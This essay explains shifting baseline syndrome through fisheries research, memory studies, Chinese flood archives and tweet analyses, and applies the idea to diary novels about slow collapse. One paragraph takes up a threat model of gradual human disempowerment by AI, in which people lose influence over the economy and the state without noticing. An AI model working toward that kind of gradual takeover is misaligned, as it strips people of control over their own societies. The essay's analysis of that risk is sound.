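# Shifting Baselines in Fiction of Slow Collapse, and as a Model for Stories of AI Disempowerment

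## What a shifting baseline is, and why slow decline is hard to tell as a story

Shifting baseline syndrome is the gradual lowering of what people count as normal. It happens because each generation, or the same people every few years, takes the conditions around it as the standard for judging later change. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly named the syndrome in a 1995 paper about fish stocks, and ecologists, psychologists and political writers have since applied the idea to other subjects. Novelists were already using a similar idea. In some novels about social collapse, society declines gradually, without a single day of collapse, as people get used to having a little less. Octavia Butler's *Parable of the Sower*, published two years before Pauly's paper, is among the best known.

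A baseline here is the earlier state against which a person judges whether things have changed. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) defines the environmental version similarly, as a person's reference point for evaluating change. Nobody can judge change without one. A fisherman who calls a catch poor means poor compared with some other catch, and Pauly asked where that other catch comes from.

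### Pauly's one-page paper

*Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* fills a single page of the journal *Trends in Ecology and Evolution*. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"* (2017), Pauly recalled that another contributor had failed to deliver a page, the editor emailed him for anything that would fill the space, and he quickly wrote down what was in his head.

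He wrote that each generation of fisheries scientists takes as its baseline the size of the stocks and the mix of species at the start of its own career, and measures change from there. By the time the next generation arrives, the stocks have fallen further, and that lower level becomes the new baseline. These scientists are trained professionals with survey data, and each of them may measure change correctly, but from the wrong starting point.

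Suppose a stock starts at 100 and loses a quarter of its size during each successive scientist's career. The first scientist sees it fall from 100 to 75, the second from 75 to about 56, the third from 56 to 42, and the fourth from 42 to 32. Each sees a loss of a quarter, which is bad but perhaps not a catastrophe. Over the four careers, the stock loses more than two thirds of its size, a decline that none of the scientists sees in full.

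Pauly identified three consequences. First, people get used to the loss. Species disappear from the catch and nobody raises an alarm, because each observer has seen only a small part of the decline. Second, people measure the damage from the wrong reference point. An economist who calculates the cost of overfishing from the fourth scientist's baseline will count a loss of 10 when the real loss is 68. Third, people set the recovery target too low. Managers who set out to "restore" the stock will bring it back to 42 and declare success.

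The last of these mistakes has real examples in fisheries. US law requires managers to rebuild depleted stocks, and Pauly told Oceana that they usually aim for 1980s levels, although huge foreign fleets were then fishing along the American coast and some stocks had already collapsed. In the same conversation, the environmental writer George Monbiot made a similar complaint about the North Sea, where the baseline is 1970, after roughly a century of mechanised fishing. Lowered expectations can also enter policy without anyone arguing for them. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) points out that officials who expect little public support for bold restoration may propose only what seems acceptable.

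The fault Pauly described is that the reference point moves without the person using it knowing. This does not mean that there is one true baseline which everybody has forgotten. When Pauly reconstructed the history of the world's fish catches, he began in 1950 for practical reasons, and he conceded that any starting date is arbitrary. A novelist also has to choose a starting date, and how much collapse a novel contains depends on which "before" the reader has to compare it with.

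### The tuna in the mackerel nets

Pauly's remedy was to take old stories seriously, and he gave an example. In the 1920s, the grandfather of his colleague Villy Christensen set mackerel nets in the Kattegat, the sea between Denmark and Sweden. Bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in them, which annoyed him because he had no market for tuna. By the time Pauly wrote, bluefin had disappeared from much of the North Sea region, and a biologist who had started work there in the 1980s would have had no particular reason to list it as missing.

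Pauly held that a report like this is as factual as a temperature reading. He noted that astronomers will use star positions and eclipses recorded in Sumerian or Chinese documents, but fisheries scientists would reject a record of a fish bigger than any now in the sea as a mere anecdote. This excludes the very evidence that could show a baseline is too low, because such evidence always looks exaggerated by present standards.

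The tuna story gives no stock size, so it can't supply a number for a population model. It does establish that bluefin were present and common enough to be a nuisance. The grandfather's irritation makes the story more believable, because fishermen have less reason to invent a nuisance than to exaggerate a trophy.

Other researchers have found evidence in equally unpromising places. In Mongabay's *Researchers interview villagers in Yorkshire to prove the unreliability of people’s perception of nature* (2009), the conservation scientist E.J. Milner-Gulland described how Julian Caldecott reconstructed the migrations of wild pigs in Borneo from the school meal records of remote villages. Milner-Gulland added that researchers have to allow for the bias in whatever records they use. Official statistics need the same care. According to Pauly, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization corrects its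 present catch figures for missing data but not its past ones. The figures therefore understate past catches and hide most of the decline since then.

### Two kinds of amnesia

Pauly described a shift between generations. Later researchers noticed that something similar can happen within one person's lifetime and gave the two processes separate names.

Generational amnesia means that younger people do not know what earlier conditions were like, because they never lived in them and nobody told them. This can happen without any individual forgetting anything. Mongabay gives the example of wolves in the western United States, which had been absent from some areas for so long that no one there remembered them as plentiful. To people in such a place, a landscape without wolves seems natural, and a plan to bring wolves back can look like an intrusion.

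In personal amnesia, a person who lived through earlier conditions comes to believe that those conditions were like the present. Milner-Gulland and her colleagues asked villagers in Yorkshire which birds had been most common twenty years before, and some named the birds that were common at the time of the interview. According to Milner-Gulland, they had been updating their memories of the past without realising it.

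The word "amnesia" fits both because people don't notice the loss. Someone who forgets an acquaintance's name knows there is a name to recall, but the villager who remembers the wrong birds notices no gap because the memory feels complete. Gao and colleagues include two related errors in the same syndrome: change blindness, in which a person fails to notice some or all of a change, and memory illusion, a false recollection that can distort when a change happened or how large it was.

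Generational and personal amnesia call for different remedies. For generational amnesia, Milner-Gulland suggested enlisting older people to tell younger ones how things were. For personal amnesia, she suggested conversation, old photographs or specimens that might jog a memory. The distinction matters for fiction too. A novelist can include an older character who remembers earlier conditions and tells the young what has been lost, but an older character with personal amnesia will sincerely tell them that it was always like this. On the whole, older people do seem to be the better informants, at least about nature. In Soga and Gaston's review of 73 studies, they held the higher baselines in 55 of the 64 measures that showed a clear direction.

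### An event that nobody notices

The mechanism is not specific to fish or birds. Monbiot has applied it to politics, to explain why people put up with despotism and the erosion of democracy: they normalise whatever surrounds them. He offers this as an analogy, and it fits more loosely than it may sound, because a society losing its liberties, unlike a declining fish population, usually includes someone who points out the loss. A novelist can still use the analogy, since a story only requires that people could plausibly behave this way.

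Slow decline is hard for a novelist to write about because a plot usually depends on an event that the characters notice, and characters whose baseline shifts don't notice the decline.

Peter Hühn's handbook article *Event and Eventfulness* helps identify what slow decline lacks as a story. Scholars of narrative use the word "event" both for any change of state and, more strictly, for a change that somebody judges to be relevant, unexpected and out of the ordinary. Hühn's example is the sentence "Mary stepped onto the ship," which by itself reports only a change of place. Her step becomes an event in the strict sense once a character, the narrator or a reader understands that she is emigrating and starting a new life. Theories of plot have mostly relied on the strict sense. Aristotle built tragedy on a reversal of fortune, ideally combined with recognition, the hero's passage from ignorance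 to knowledge. Goethe defined the novella as the telling of an unheard-of occurrence.

Hühn reports a similar test from the historians Andreas Suter and Manfred Hettling. A sequence of actions counts as an event if contemporaries find it disquieting and contrary to their expectations, if those expectations were shared across the society, and if it leads to structural changes that the people involved perceive and discuss. Incremental collapse, a breakdown made of many small losses, none of which the people living through it treat as decisive, meets almost none of these conditions. The structure changes drastically, but expectations sink along with conditions, so nothing contradicts them and recognition in Aristotle's sense never comes.

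Rob Nixon, a professor of English, uses the term "slow violence" for harm that is gradual and spread out, such as toxic drift or the thawing of the ice caps. In Nieman Storyboard's *Slow violence and environmental storytelling*, he argues that news organisations pass over such harm because it lacks spectacle and seldom ends tidily. He admires artists who have found a way around this. In the documentary *Gasland*, Josh Fox goes from house to house near gas drilling sites and has the owners hold a cigarette lighter to the running tap, and the water catches fire. The scene shows the result of years of seepage into an aquifer in a few seconds. Wangari Maathai, the Kenyan campaigner, compared the topsoil Kenya loses to its rivers with territory lost to an invading army.

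These are good solutions to Nixon's problem, an inattentive public, but they are less useful for a story about shifting baselines. If a novelist gives the characters tap water that burns, the reader will see the decline, but so will the characters, and the novel will no longer be about people who fail to see it.

Some theorists would say that certain processes do not fit into stories at all. The literary scholar H. Porter Abbott calls them "unnarratable", and *Limits of Narrative Science*, an essay in the journal *Partial Answers*, develops the idea using evolutionary biology. Slow social decline is probably easier to narrate, because it takes place within human lives, among people who want things and act to get them, even if they never see their actions add up to a turning point.

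Hühn's article also contains a solution. A change can be an event for the reader without being one for the characters, and many small changes can together make up one large event, as when a historian treats the whole French Revolution as a single turning point. Hühn mentions that a wedding or an initiation is momentous for those who go through it but quite predictable to an informed observer. A novel of shifting baselines needs the reverse, with the reader feeling the shock while the characters go on with their day.

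One answer is the diary novel, told in dated entries by a narrator who does not know what comes next. *Diary Fiction* (Abbott, 1984) stresses that the act of writing the diary influences what happens in the story. For slow decline, though, the dates may be more useful. A diarist judges each day by the standard of that day, and the earlier entries stay on the page after the standard has moved, so a reader can compare them even if the diarist never does. *Parable of the Sower* takes this form.

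*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small transfers to AI, without a sudden takeover. A writer might want the same model for a story about this. In the milder version of the scenario, the economy grows and people may stay wealthy while their share in its decisions shrinks, so prosperity could hide the change. Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection that people would notice and stop the process mainly by arguing that economic, cultural and political pressures reinforce one another, which explains why people might be unable to stop it. A shifting baseline would add a reason why people might not feel, day to day, that they had lost anything.

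## How the sense of normal moves between generations and within one life

Generational amnesia and personal amnesia have different causes, but both make a change feel smaller than it is, and the same arithmetic describes how. People form their baselines from the past conditions they remember, giving some more weight than others. A fisherman may think mostly of his first seasons, while someone who complains about the heat may think mostly of the last few summers.

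### How a large change can feel small

Felt change is the present state minus a weighted average of remembered past states:

$$F_t = x_t - \sum_{k} w_k \, x_{t-k}$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of things in year $t$, such as the size of a fish stock or the average temperature, and $w_k$ is the weight a person gives to the state $k$ years earlier, $x_{t-k}$. The weights add up to one. With generational amnesia, a person gives zero weight to every year before their own experience. Within one life, the weight can move towards recent years even though the person lived through the earlier ones.

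Suppose that conditions change by the same amount, $r$, every year. The state $k$ years ago then differs from the present by $k$ times $r$, and the formula reduces to

$$F = r \times L, \qquad L = \sum_{k} k \, w_k$$

$L$, the average memory lag, is the mean age of the memories in the baseline. The total change grows every year, but the felt change stays constant because neither the yearly rate nor $L$ depends on how long the trend has lasted.

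If a place warms by 0.04°C a year and people judge the weather against memories that are four years old on average, they feel a warming of 0.04 × 4 = 0.16°C. They feel the same 0.16°C after ten years, when the total warming is 0.4°C, and after fifty years, when it is 2°C.

A fish stock that falls by 2% a year shows how the baseline moves between generations. Each fisherman works for 30 years and compares the sea at the end of his career with the sea at the start, so his baseline puts all its weight on a single year, with a lag of 30 years. (Percentages call for ratios instead of differences, but the logic is the same.) After 30 years, 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, of the stock is left, so each fisherman sees a loss of about 45%. After three careers in a row, about 16% is left, a loss of 84%. Measured in tonnes, each fisherman sees a smaller loss than the one before him. If the stock starts at 100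 tonnes, the first sees 45 disappear, the second 25 and the third 14, so the third might reasonably think that the worst is over.

So people mostly feel how fast things are changing, and hardly at all how far they have already changed. A decline that speeds up will feel worse. If it stops, people no longer feel any change once their baseline no longer includes a better year, even though nothing has come back. A small recovery can feel like a triumph. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing Jason Mark's *The Earth Said Remember Me*, gives the example of monarch butterflies that reappeared at a famous sanctuary in Pacific Grove, California, after a year with none. Mia Monroe, a park ranger who had co-founded a census of the butterflies, thought too much joy was misplaced because the numbers were nowhere near what they had once been.

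Baselines also shift when conditions improve. Mark grew up in the 1980s, when bald eagles were endangered and very rare in the United States. He and his daughter now see them at the county dump, and she thinks of them as ordinary birds.

The formula assumes that people remember past states correctly, which the Yorkshire villagers who named the wrong birds did not. If people's memory of the past drifts towards the present, they feel even less change. The formula also leaves out how much harm the present state does, so a person can feel no change and still be badly off.

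### What older fishers remember

By 2005, fish populations in Mexico's Gulf of California had been falling steeply for about sixty years. Researchers interviewed 108 fishers there from three generations and asked which species and fishing sites had once been plentiful but no longer were. The old fishers named five times as many depleted species as the young ones and four times as many depleted sites. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large species had ever been common, although people who had caught many of them were still alive.

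The researchers found no evidence that younger fishers had experienced a slower rate of loss than older ones. The formula predicts this for a steady decline, in which all generations experience the same rate of loss but older ones have seen more of the total.

Some of the gap would exist even in a healthy sea, because a man who has fished for fifty years has had more days to make his best catch, and more time to see a species disappear, than a man who has fished for ten. But it is hard to explain a 25-fold difference that way. Older fishermen might also exaggerate, but evidence from elsewhere in the same sea supports their accounts. According to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Study Reveals Impacts of Fisheries on Gulf of California Coastal Marine Ecosystems*, sharks and several kinds of grouper were among the most important catches in the 1970s and had become rare by 2000. *Quantifying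 Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* found that older fishers in the northern part of the gulf also reported a greater decline since 1970 than younger ones did.

Young fishers may also believe that the scarcity is natural. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* describes such a case at Arraial do Cabo in Brazil. Of the older fishers who worked with beach seines, nets hauled in from the shore, 73% said that people had overfished a certain shark. Beginners believed that the shark was naturally rare in the region. They were right that there were few sharks, but they had no reason to think that people had caused the scarcity.

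In Soga and Gaston's review, older people had the higher baseline on 55 measures and younger people on nine, while another 13 were too mixed to classify. Older people therefore had the higher baseline on 86% of the measures with a clear direction, or 71% if the mixed ones are included.

These figures come from vote counting. Each measure counts as one vote for whichever side it favours, regardless of the size or statistical significance of the difference. The total therefore shows how often older people's baselines were higher, but not by how much. Results varied widely among the studies that measured the size of the gap. In one from Alaska, the share of people who perceived worse or scarcer water was more than 70% lower in the younger generations than in the older ones. Others found almost no difference.

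The studies were of moderate quality, scoring an average of 2 out of 5. About four fifths of the measures came from people who work directly with natural resources, such as fishers and farmers. The clearest results came from research on depleted resources, mainly fisheries, where 22 of 23 measures favoured the older group, compared with 24 of 31 in research on climate change. Soga and Gaston suspect that publication bias explains part of this difference, because researchers who study fisheries often set out to find an age gap, and those who found none may not have published.

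Faulty memory is a more serious rival explanation. If people tend to remember the past as better than it was, the old will report a bigger decline than the young even where nothing has changed. Only a few of the studies had good records of past conditions to check these reports against. Soga and Gaston think the effect was probably small, because nearly all the studies took place where the environment was getting worse. That supports older people's reports that conditions declined, but they may still exaggerate by how much, which could explain part of the gap between generations. No study in the review followed the same people over the years, which would have helped to separate exaggeration from accurate memory.

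In *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, Da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) interviewed residents of two communities in northeastern Brazil, one beside a heavily degraded forest and one beside a forest that a sugar company protects. They showed people pictures of ten native medicinal trees and shrubs and asked whether each had become more common, less common or neither since the person's childhood or first contact with it. They expected older residents to report more change than younger ones, especially beside the degraded forest, but the answers were fairly similar across age groups in both communities.

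This counts against any simple rule that more degradation brings more forgetting. But respondents could give only three answers, which makes this a weak test of how far baselines had moved. Someone who has seen a tree species decline by four fifths and someone who has seen it decline by a tenth will both answer "less common". In a steady decline everyone notices some loss, but generations differ in how much they notice.

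### Chinese archives and tree rings

Interviews reach back only as far as living memory, but Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia*, looked for shifting baselines among people who died centuries ago. They graded each year between 1470 and 1900 on a five-step scale from severely dry to severely wet, using official histories, local gazetteers and other records of floods and droughts in the Yellow River basin. Then they compared the grades with tree rings, which also record wet and dry years but don't depend on what anybody thought of the weather.

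If chroniclers judged each year by what they remembered rather than by one fixed standard, their accounts should agree better with the tree rings when each ring is compared with the few decades before it than with the average for the whole period. To test this, Song and colleagues recalculated the tree-ring series with a moving baseline. For a window of $w$ years, they took each year's value, subtracted the average of the latest $w$ years and divided by how much those years had varied. The subtraction is the felt-change formula with equal weights. The division accounts for recent variability, since a flood has to be bigger to stand out after a run of wild weather.

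The agreement improved slightly. With the whole period as the baseline, the rank correlation between archives and tree rings was 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both put the years in the same order. The best moving baseline raised this by 5.37%, to about 0.20. When the researchers took the period in overlapping 200-year stretches, the best windows were mostly between 20 and 40 years, with an average of 33, and the gain reached 19.65%. A gain of that size would raise the overall correlation to about 0.23.

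A correlation of 0.19 is about as high as anyone could expect from the chroniclers, because tree rings are a noisy record too. In the twentieth century, when instruments measured rainfall directly, tree rings correlated with it at only 0.21. A better reason for caution is that the researchers tried many window lengths and reported the best, and a search like that will usually find some improvement by luck. In four of the twelve 200-year stretches, the correlation was not statistically significant to begin with.

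The result is more persuasive because the best windows cluster around the length of a generation. To see what could produce that clustering, Song and colleagues built an agent-based model, a simulation of many individuals who each follow simple rules. The individuals were chroniclers who lived through randomly varying weather, died and were replaced. The more unusual a year seemed to them, the more likely they were to write it down, and some of the records were later lost. In one version, each chronicler judged the weather against his own lifetime, and in the other, against the whole surviving archive.

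The researchers then analysed the simulated archives the same way as the real ones. When the chroniclers relied on their own experience, agreement with the weather peaked at a window of about a generation, as in the real data, and where it peaked depended almost entirely on how long they lived. When they used the archive, agreement kept rising as the window grew.

In the model, personal memory is enough to produce the pattern, and one plausible alternative does not produce it. This doesn't show that the real chroniclers worked this way, and a peak near the length of a life is not very surprising, since the researchers gave the simulated chroniclers a memory that long. The contrast between the two versions is still useful. China had an enormous written record of earlier floods, but the men adding to it seem to have judged the latest flood mainly by the ones they had seen. In an entry from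 October 1746, a chronicler wrote only that the Tao River had risen higher than in previous years.

The weather in this study went up and down without any long decline. Judging things against a moving baseline is evidently normal, and it misleads people most when the changes all go in one direction.

### What people stopped tweeting about

A baseline can also move much faster than one generation replaces another. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured the speed using all 2.18 billion tweets with a known location in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the tweets containing weather words in each county and week, and looked at how the count changed when the temperature differed from what was usual for that county and week in the 1980s.

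People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusual. But some counties had already had several years of similar weather and others had not, and this allowed the researchers to see what repetition does. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C below the old average drew extra comment where it was new. After more than five years of such weeks in a row, it drew none. From this, Moore and colleagues worked out which past years people were using as their standard. Their equation has the same form as the felt-change formula, with weights that they estimated from the tweets:

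$$B_t = \sum_{k=2}^{8} w_k \, T_{t-k}$$

The baseline $B_t$ is a weighted sum of the temperatures $T$ from two to eight years ago, with the most weight on those from two to four years ago. With these weights, a sudden, permanent change in temperature would stand out fully at first, begin to seem normal after two years and be unremarkable after eight.

The researchers applied this baseline to 40 simulations of the American climate in the twenty-first century under a scenario of very high emissions. Although the warming is enormous relative to 1981–2010, temperatures are only slightly above the moving baseline, which represents what people expect. In about a quarter of years they are below it, so people would find those years a bit cool despite the fastest warming in recorded history.

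People might stop remarking on bad weather because they have adapted, by buying an air conditioner or changing their working hours, so that it no longer does them much harm. They might also stop because they have come to expect it, even though it harms them as much as before. We can't tell from the number of tweets about the weather which of these has happened.

Moore and colleagues therefore looked for signs of harm in tweets that contained no weather words, using two programs that score the emotional tone of a text. In unusually cold weeks in winter and unusually hot, humid weeks in summer, these tweets were more negative. If people were adapting, this effect should have faded along with the comments about the weather. But after five to ten years of the same unusual temperatures, when hardly anyone was remarking on them, moods were still worse.

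People still suffered from the harm after they had stopped remarking on it. In terms of the formula, how much people comment depends on the felt change, while their mood seems to depend on the actual weather. Moore and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the fable of the frog that stays in slowly warming water until it is cooked, though real frogs leave heating water if they can.

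The researchers took the weights from cold weather because the results for heat were less precise, so their forecast for a warming country depends on how people got used to cold. They compared places with different histories and did not follow the same individuals. They also studied only average temperatures, and note that storms, floods and fires may be harder to get used to. They found no sign of adaptation in the tone of tweets, but some people may still have adapted.

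A woman who no longer tweets about the heat doesn't necessarily have personal amnesia. She may remember the cooler summers of her childhood perfectly well and have nothing new to say. Unlike the villagers in Yorkshire, who had a false memory, the people on Twitter may only have had a new standard for what is normal. An outside observer would find it hard to tell the two apart until somebody asked about the past directly.

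### When bad things become common

Bad conditions can also seem normal because the word for them has changed meaning. If people come to use "dangerous" only for what is unusually dangerous, streets can get worse while the number they call dangerous stays the same. The closest psychological research seems to be *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), though it is easy to cite the paper for more than it shows.

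In the first of seven experiments, students looked at a thousand dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and decided whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The shift still happened when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become less common, and when they asked students to answer consistently and offered them money for doing so.

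In later experiments with more serious material, participants began to see neutral faces as threats as threatening faces became rarer. Participants acting as an ethics committee began to reject harmless research proposals once unethical ones became scarce. Levari and colleagues suggest that this may be why people who work to reduce a social problem often fail to notice that they are succeeding.

In a slow collapse, bad cases become more common, but six of the seven experiments only made the thing people were looking for less common. The fifth experiment raised the share of dots from the blue half from 6% to 50%, and students became less likely to call the in-between dots blue. A story of decline needs this kind of shift, in which people's idea of something narrows as they see more of it. But the experiment had 22 usable participants, some of them in a comparison group that saw no increase,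 and it used only coloured dots. No experiment in the series made threats or unethical proposals more common.

A later experiment by another team does not fill the gap, because it repeats the first dot experiment with different pictures. The pictures showed either thin or overweight bodies, so raising the share of thin ones from 50% to 94% lowered the share of overweight ones from 50% to 6%. As the share of thin bodies rose, the young women who took part became more likely to call in-between bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking, which repeats published psychology experiments, did not get the same result with 201 participants, although it thinks the likely reason was a weak design that showed too few in-between bodies.

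The same symmetry gives the idea some indirect support. When bad days become common, good days become rare, and people who behave like the students with the blue dots should start to count middling days as good. This would be expected if people judge each thing by where it lies in the range of what they have recently seen and by how it ranks against the rest, an explanation that Albrecht and Spektor discuss in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*. When Levari later widened the range of the rare category while making it rarer, the effect shrank or disappeared, which suggests that a few extreme examples can keep a standard in place.

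However, the effect does not always occur. According to Albrecht and Spektor, it seems to occur when people judge the size of women's bodies but not men's, so existing beliefs probably matter too. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that visual search experiments usually find the opposite effect, in which people looking for a rare target become less willing to call an unclear item a target and miss more targets. The direction may depend on the task. People sorting the day's events into good and bad might relax their standard as things get worse, while people watching for one particular danger might see it more readily as it spreads. The experiments make it plausible that people in a declining society would relax their standards, but they fall well short of establishing it.

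### Whether people are simply no worse off

One objection to all this research is that people may accept these changes because the changes don't hurt them, in which case there would be nothing to explain. For example, a fisherman's grandson who works in an office doesn't need to know how many groupers there used to be.

The environmental journalist Jason Mark takes nearly the opposite view in *The Earth Said Remember Me* (2026), a book about shifting baselines for general readers. He regards environmental amnesia as one of the main reasons societies have responded so weakly to climate change and extinction. He told Harpignies, in *The Earth Said Remember Me: An Interview with Jason Mark*, that people don't necessarily stop caring, but slowly stop noticing and then fail to remember. His remedy is to keep records, and much of the book is about volunteers who count butterflies, measure glaciers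 or help salmon recover.

*Decoupling Syndrome*, a friendly review of the book in Breakthrough Journal, accepts that baselines shift but argues that Mark is really describing people who overlook the loss of wildlife because they depend on it less. In the reviewer's account, most people today live in cities, get their water from treatment works and their protein from farms, and eat crops pollinated by commercially managed bees. As societies have come to depend less on wild nature, their members have become better off and more isolated from other species. The reviewer adds that natural disasters now kill fewer people and cause less hardship as populations grow richer.

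If people lose track of a decline because it no longer affects them, those who depend on the resource should keep the best track of it. But in the research on fishers, who make their living from the sea, the gap between old and young is at least as clear as among anyone else. The harm should also fade as people comment less, but it did not among the Twitter users Moore and colleagues studied. The reviewer's example of wildfire smoke also fits Mark's account better. People in the United States still have to breathe the smoke, which has become much worse over the last decade, even though they have come to treat it as an expected nuisance.

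The reviewer's argument is stronger for butterflies and other wildlife that few people depend on. Most Americans would lose no income if every monarch disappeared, and it would be odd to call their calm a failure of perception. Even the fishers are a less clear example than they seem. At Arraial do Cabo, species that fishermen once ignored or used only as bait have become the main catch. A young man who sells those fish may earn as good a living as his grandfather did. His income this year will not reflect the fact that he has fewer kinds of fish left to turn to if these run out too.

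Asking people whether they are worse off can't settle whether they are, because they compare the present with a baseline that may have moved. Someone whose baseline has not moved may answer differently. Mark uses the philosopher Glenn Albrecht's word "solastalgia" for what such a person feels, a kind of homesickness in people who have stayed at home while the place changed around them. Outside measures are more helpful, such as deaths, debts, hours without water and, more crudely, the tone of tweets about other subjects. If such measures improve while people stop talking about a change, people have probably adapted to it.

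Mark's larger claim, that forgetting is a main cause of inaction, is harder to test. Moore and colleagues made a first attempt. They found that belief in climate change was related to how warm a county had been compared with its own recent past, even after controlling for its total warming since the 1980s. They call this an initial result, and belief doesn't necessarily lead to action. People who remember what they have lost may still do nothing because they lack the power, or because the people who gain from the loss are stronger.

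## How a diary shows readers a change that the diarist accepts

In a diary novel about slow decline, the reader still judges events by the baseline that the diarist has lost, and so sees a loss where the diarist sees an ordinary day. Most of the story's meaning comes from this difference, which the diarist never has to state.

Suppose that a woman in a city with a failing water supply keeps a diary for six years. Three of her entries might look like this:

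| Entry | Hours of water that day | Hours she expected | Change she feels | Change the reader feels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, year 1: "Bad day. Water off for two hours and no warning." | 22 | 24 | −2 | −2 |
| March, year 3: "Water came on at ten, as usual." | 14 | 14 | 0 | −10 |
| March, year 6: "Good day. We had water for two hours before breakfast." | 2 | 1 | +1 | −22 |

The supply nearly disappears while her verdict on it improves from "bad" to "good". In the terms of the felt-change formula, she compares the day's water, $x_t$, with a moving baseline, $B_t$. The reader compares it with the baseline from the start of the book, $B_0$. The distance between what the two of them feel is

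$$(x_t - B_t) - (x_t - B_0) = B_0 - B_t$$

The gap between the diarist's judgment of a day and the reader's depends only on how far her baseline has moved, not on how much water she had that day. A good day can therefore disturb the reader as much as a bad one. It may disturb the reader more, because her pleasure shows most plainly how little she has come to expect.

Readers often know something a narrator doesn't, usually a secret or a cause. Two of the novels examined in *Epistolary Embodiment(s) in 21st-Century British Climate Change Novels* (Battiloro, 2025) work like this. In David Mitchell's *Cloud Atlas*, Adam Ewing, an American notary, keeps a journal while crossing the Pacific in the nineteenth century. His doctor is slowly poisoning him to rob him, but Ewing blames his symptoms on a tropical parasite. In Guinevere Glasfurd's *The Year Without Summer*, the eruption of Mount Tambora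 in 1815 ruins the next summer for people in England, Switzerland and Vermont who never meet, and none of them understands the whole of what is happening. Ewing knows that he is ill, and Glasfurd's characters know that they are cold and hungry, but they don't know why. The woman with the water diary, by contrast, could explain the shortage and still call the day a good one.

The device fails if the reader's baseline moves too. Over four hundred pages, a reader can get used to dry taps, particularly one who expected a catastrophe. Readers also bring baselines from their own lives, and someone who has two hours of water a day at home might find the sixth year unremarkable. A novelist who wants readers to keep noticing the change has to keep reminders of the earlier conditions in the text.

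### What lasts in an entry and what drifts

Dates, counts, prices and yes-or-no events mean much the same in the sixth year of a diary as in the first. Words like "bad", "usual" and "safe" change meaning, because they describe how a day compares with what the diarist expected. The Chinese flood chronicles suggest that even official records reflect their writers' baseline. A diary novel needs both kinds of language. The figures show the reader that the supply is failing, and the adjectives show that the diarist has accepted it. Without the figures, her life would seem to be getting better.

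Even fixed markers, such as prices and counts, can change in meaning over the course of a diary. If a loaf costs 2 in one entry and 10 in a later one, that may only be inflation. But if the diarist also mentions that her daily pay has gone from 100 to 200, the reader can work out that a loaf has risen from a fiftieth of a day's pay to a twentieth. Counts depend on what people include in them. If a diarist reports the number of robberies on her street each month but gradually stops including the ones in which nobody got hurt, the number can fall while the street gets more dangerous.

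A diarist can even lose track of dates and times. Battiloro points out that a grandfather clock on the Chatham Islands disagrees with Ewing's pocket watch by hours, and that Ewing later can't say when he reached a summit because he forgot to wind the watch. Battiloro reads this as a sign that the colonies unsettle a European's sense of time. Losing the dates would do more damage in a novel of collapse, because every other marker depends on the reader knowing when the diarist recorded it. It might still be worth making the narrator unsure of the month once, near the end.

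The gaps between entries help show the change as much as the entries do. If the woman wrote about the water every day, the reader would see the supply shrink by a few minutes at a time, as she does, and would probably get used to it too. By skipping two years, the novelist leaves out the steps by which she adapted. But the reader may assume that a disaster happened during a long gap. A drop from fourteen hours of water to two, with nothing in between, looks like the result of a war or a burst dam, and the reader may spend the next chapter waiting to hear about it. An offhand reference to some middle stage ("we still had the evening water then") is enough to prevent this.

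The diarist's surprise also fades from her wording. In the first year, the outage is the subject of the entry and she is indignant about it. By the third, she mentions it only in passing, and later she may not mention it at all. In the tweets that Moore and colleagues studied, people likewise commented less and less on the weather, but their moods stayed worse. A novelist can use both effects. The woman stops writing about the water, but she sleeps badly, quarrels with her sister and has one stomach illness after another, and never connects these things.

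When the diarist stops mentioning the water shortage, though, readers can't tell whether the water came back, she stopped noticing, or the author lost interest. An indirect mention can settle the question. If she writes that she washed her son's hair as a birthday present, readers know that water is still scarce and that she sees nothing odd in the gift.

Diarists can reread their diaries, which creates a difficulty peculiar to the form. Ewing looks back at the previous day's entry and is appalled: "How perversely it reads, how flippant I was!" Battiloro treats the journal as a record of moral development that depends on such corrections. Ewing calls the islanders a "jungle breed" at the start, and by the end he has resolved to work for the abolition of slavery. His standards move closer to a modern reader's. In a story about people who accept a decline, rereading would be awkward. The woman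 has the evidence in her desk drawer, so the novelist has to give her a reason for not looking at it, or let her look and feel nothing. She could also look and understand, which would be the recognition scene that slow decline otherwise lacks, but she would then no longer accept the change.

Letters have a different weakness. Battiloro, drawing on the critic Janet Altman, points out that a letter has a reader inside the story, who influences what the writer says and how. A woman writing to a sister abroad would explain that the water no longer runs all day, because her sister remembers when it did. She would use her sister's baseline to make herself understood. She might also arrange the facts for effect, as Glasfurd's ship's surgeon does when he saves up his letters to his wife so that she will receive them as "a story in parts, well told". A diarist has less reason to explain what everybody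 around her already knows. But a diarist may also intend to be read. Ewing hides his journal from the crew, but arranges for it to reach his family when he thinks he is dying.

### A lake that freezes or does not

Some of the best evidence that yes-or-no markers make slow change visible comes from research on graphs. The research began in 2020, when Grace Liu, then an undergraduate at Princeton, wanted to know how often Lake Carnegie, a skating lake in the town, had frozen over the past century. She interviewed long-term residents and searched old newspapers, including the *Daily Princetonian* and *Town Topics*. According to Princeton University (2021), she also compared the lake with 19 others around the world that freeze in some years and not in others, and found the same decline in how often they froze.

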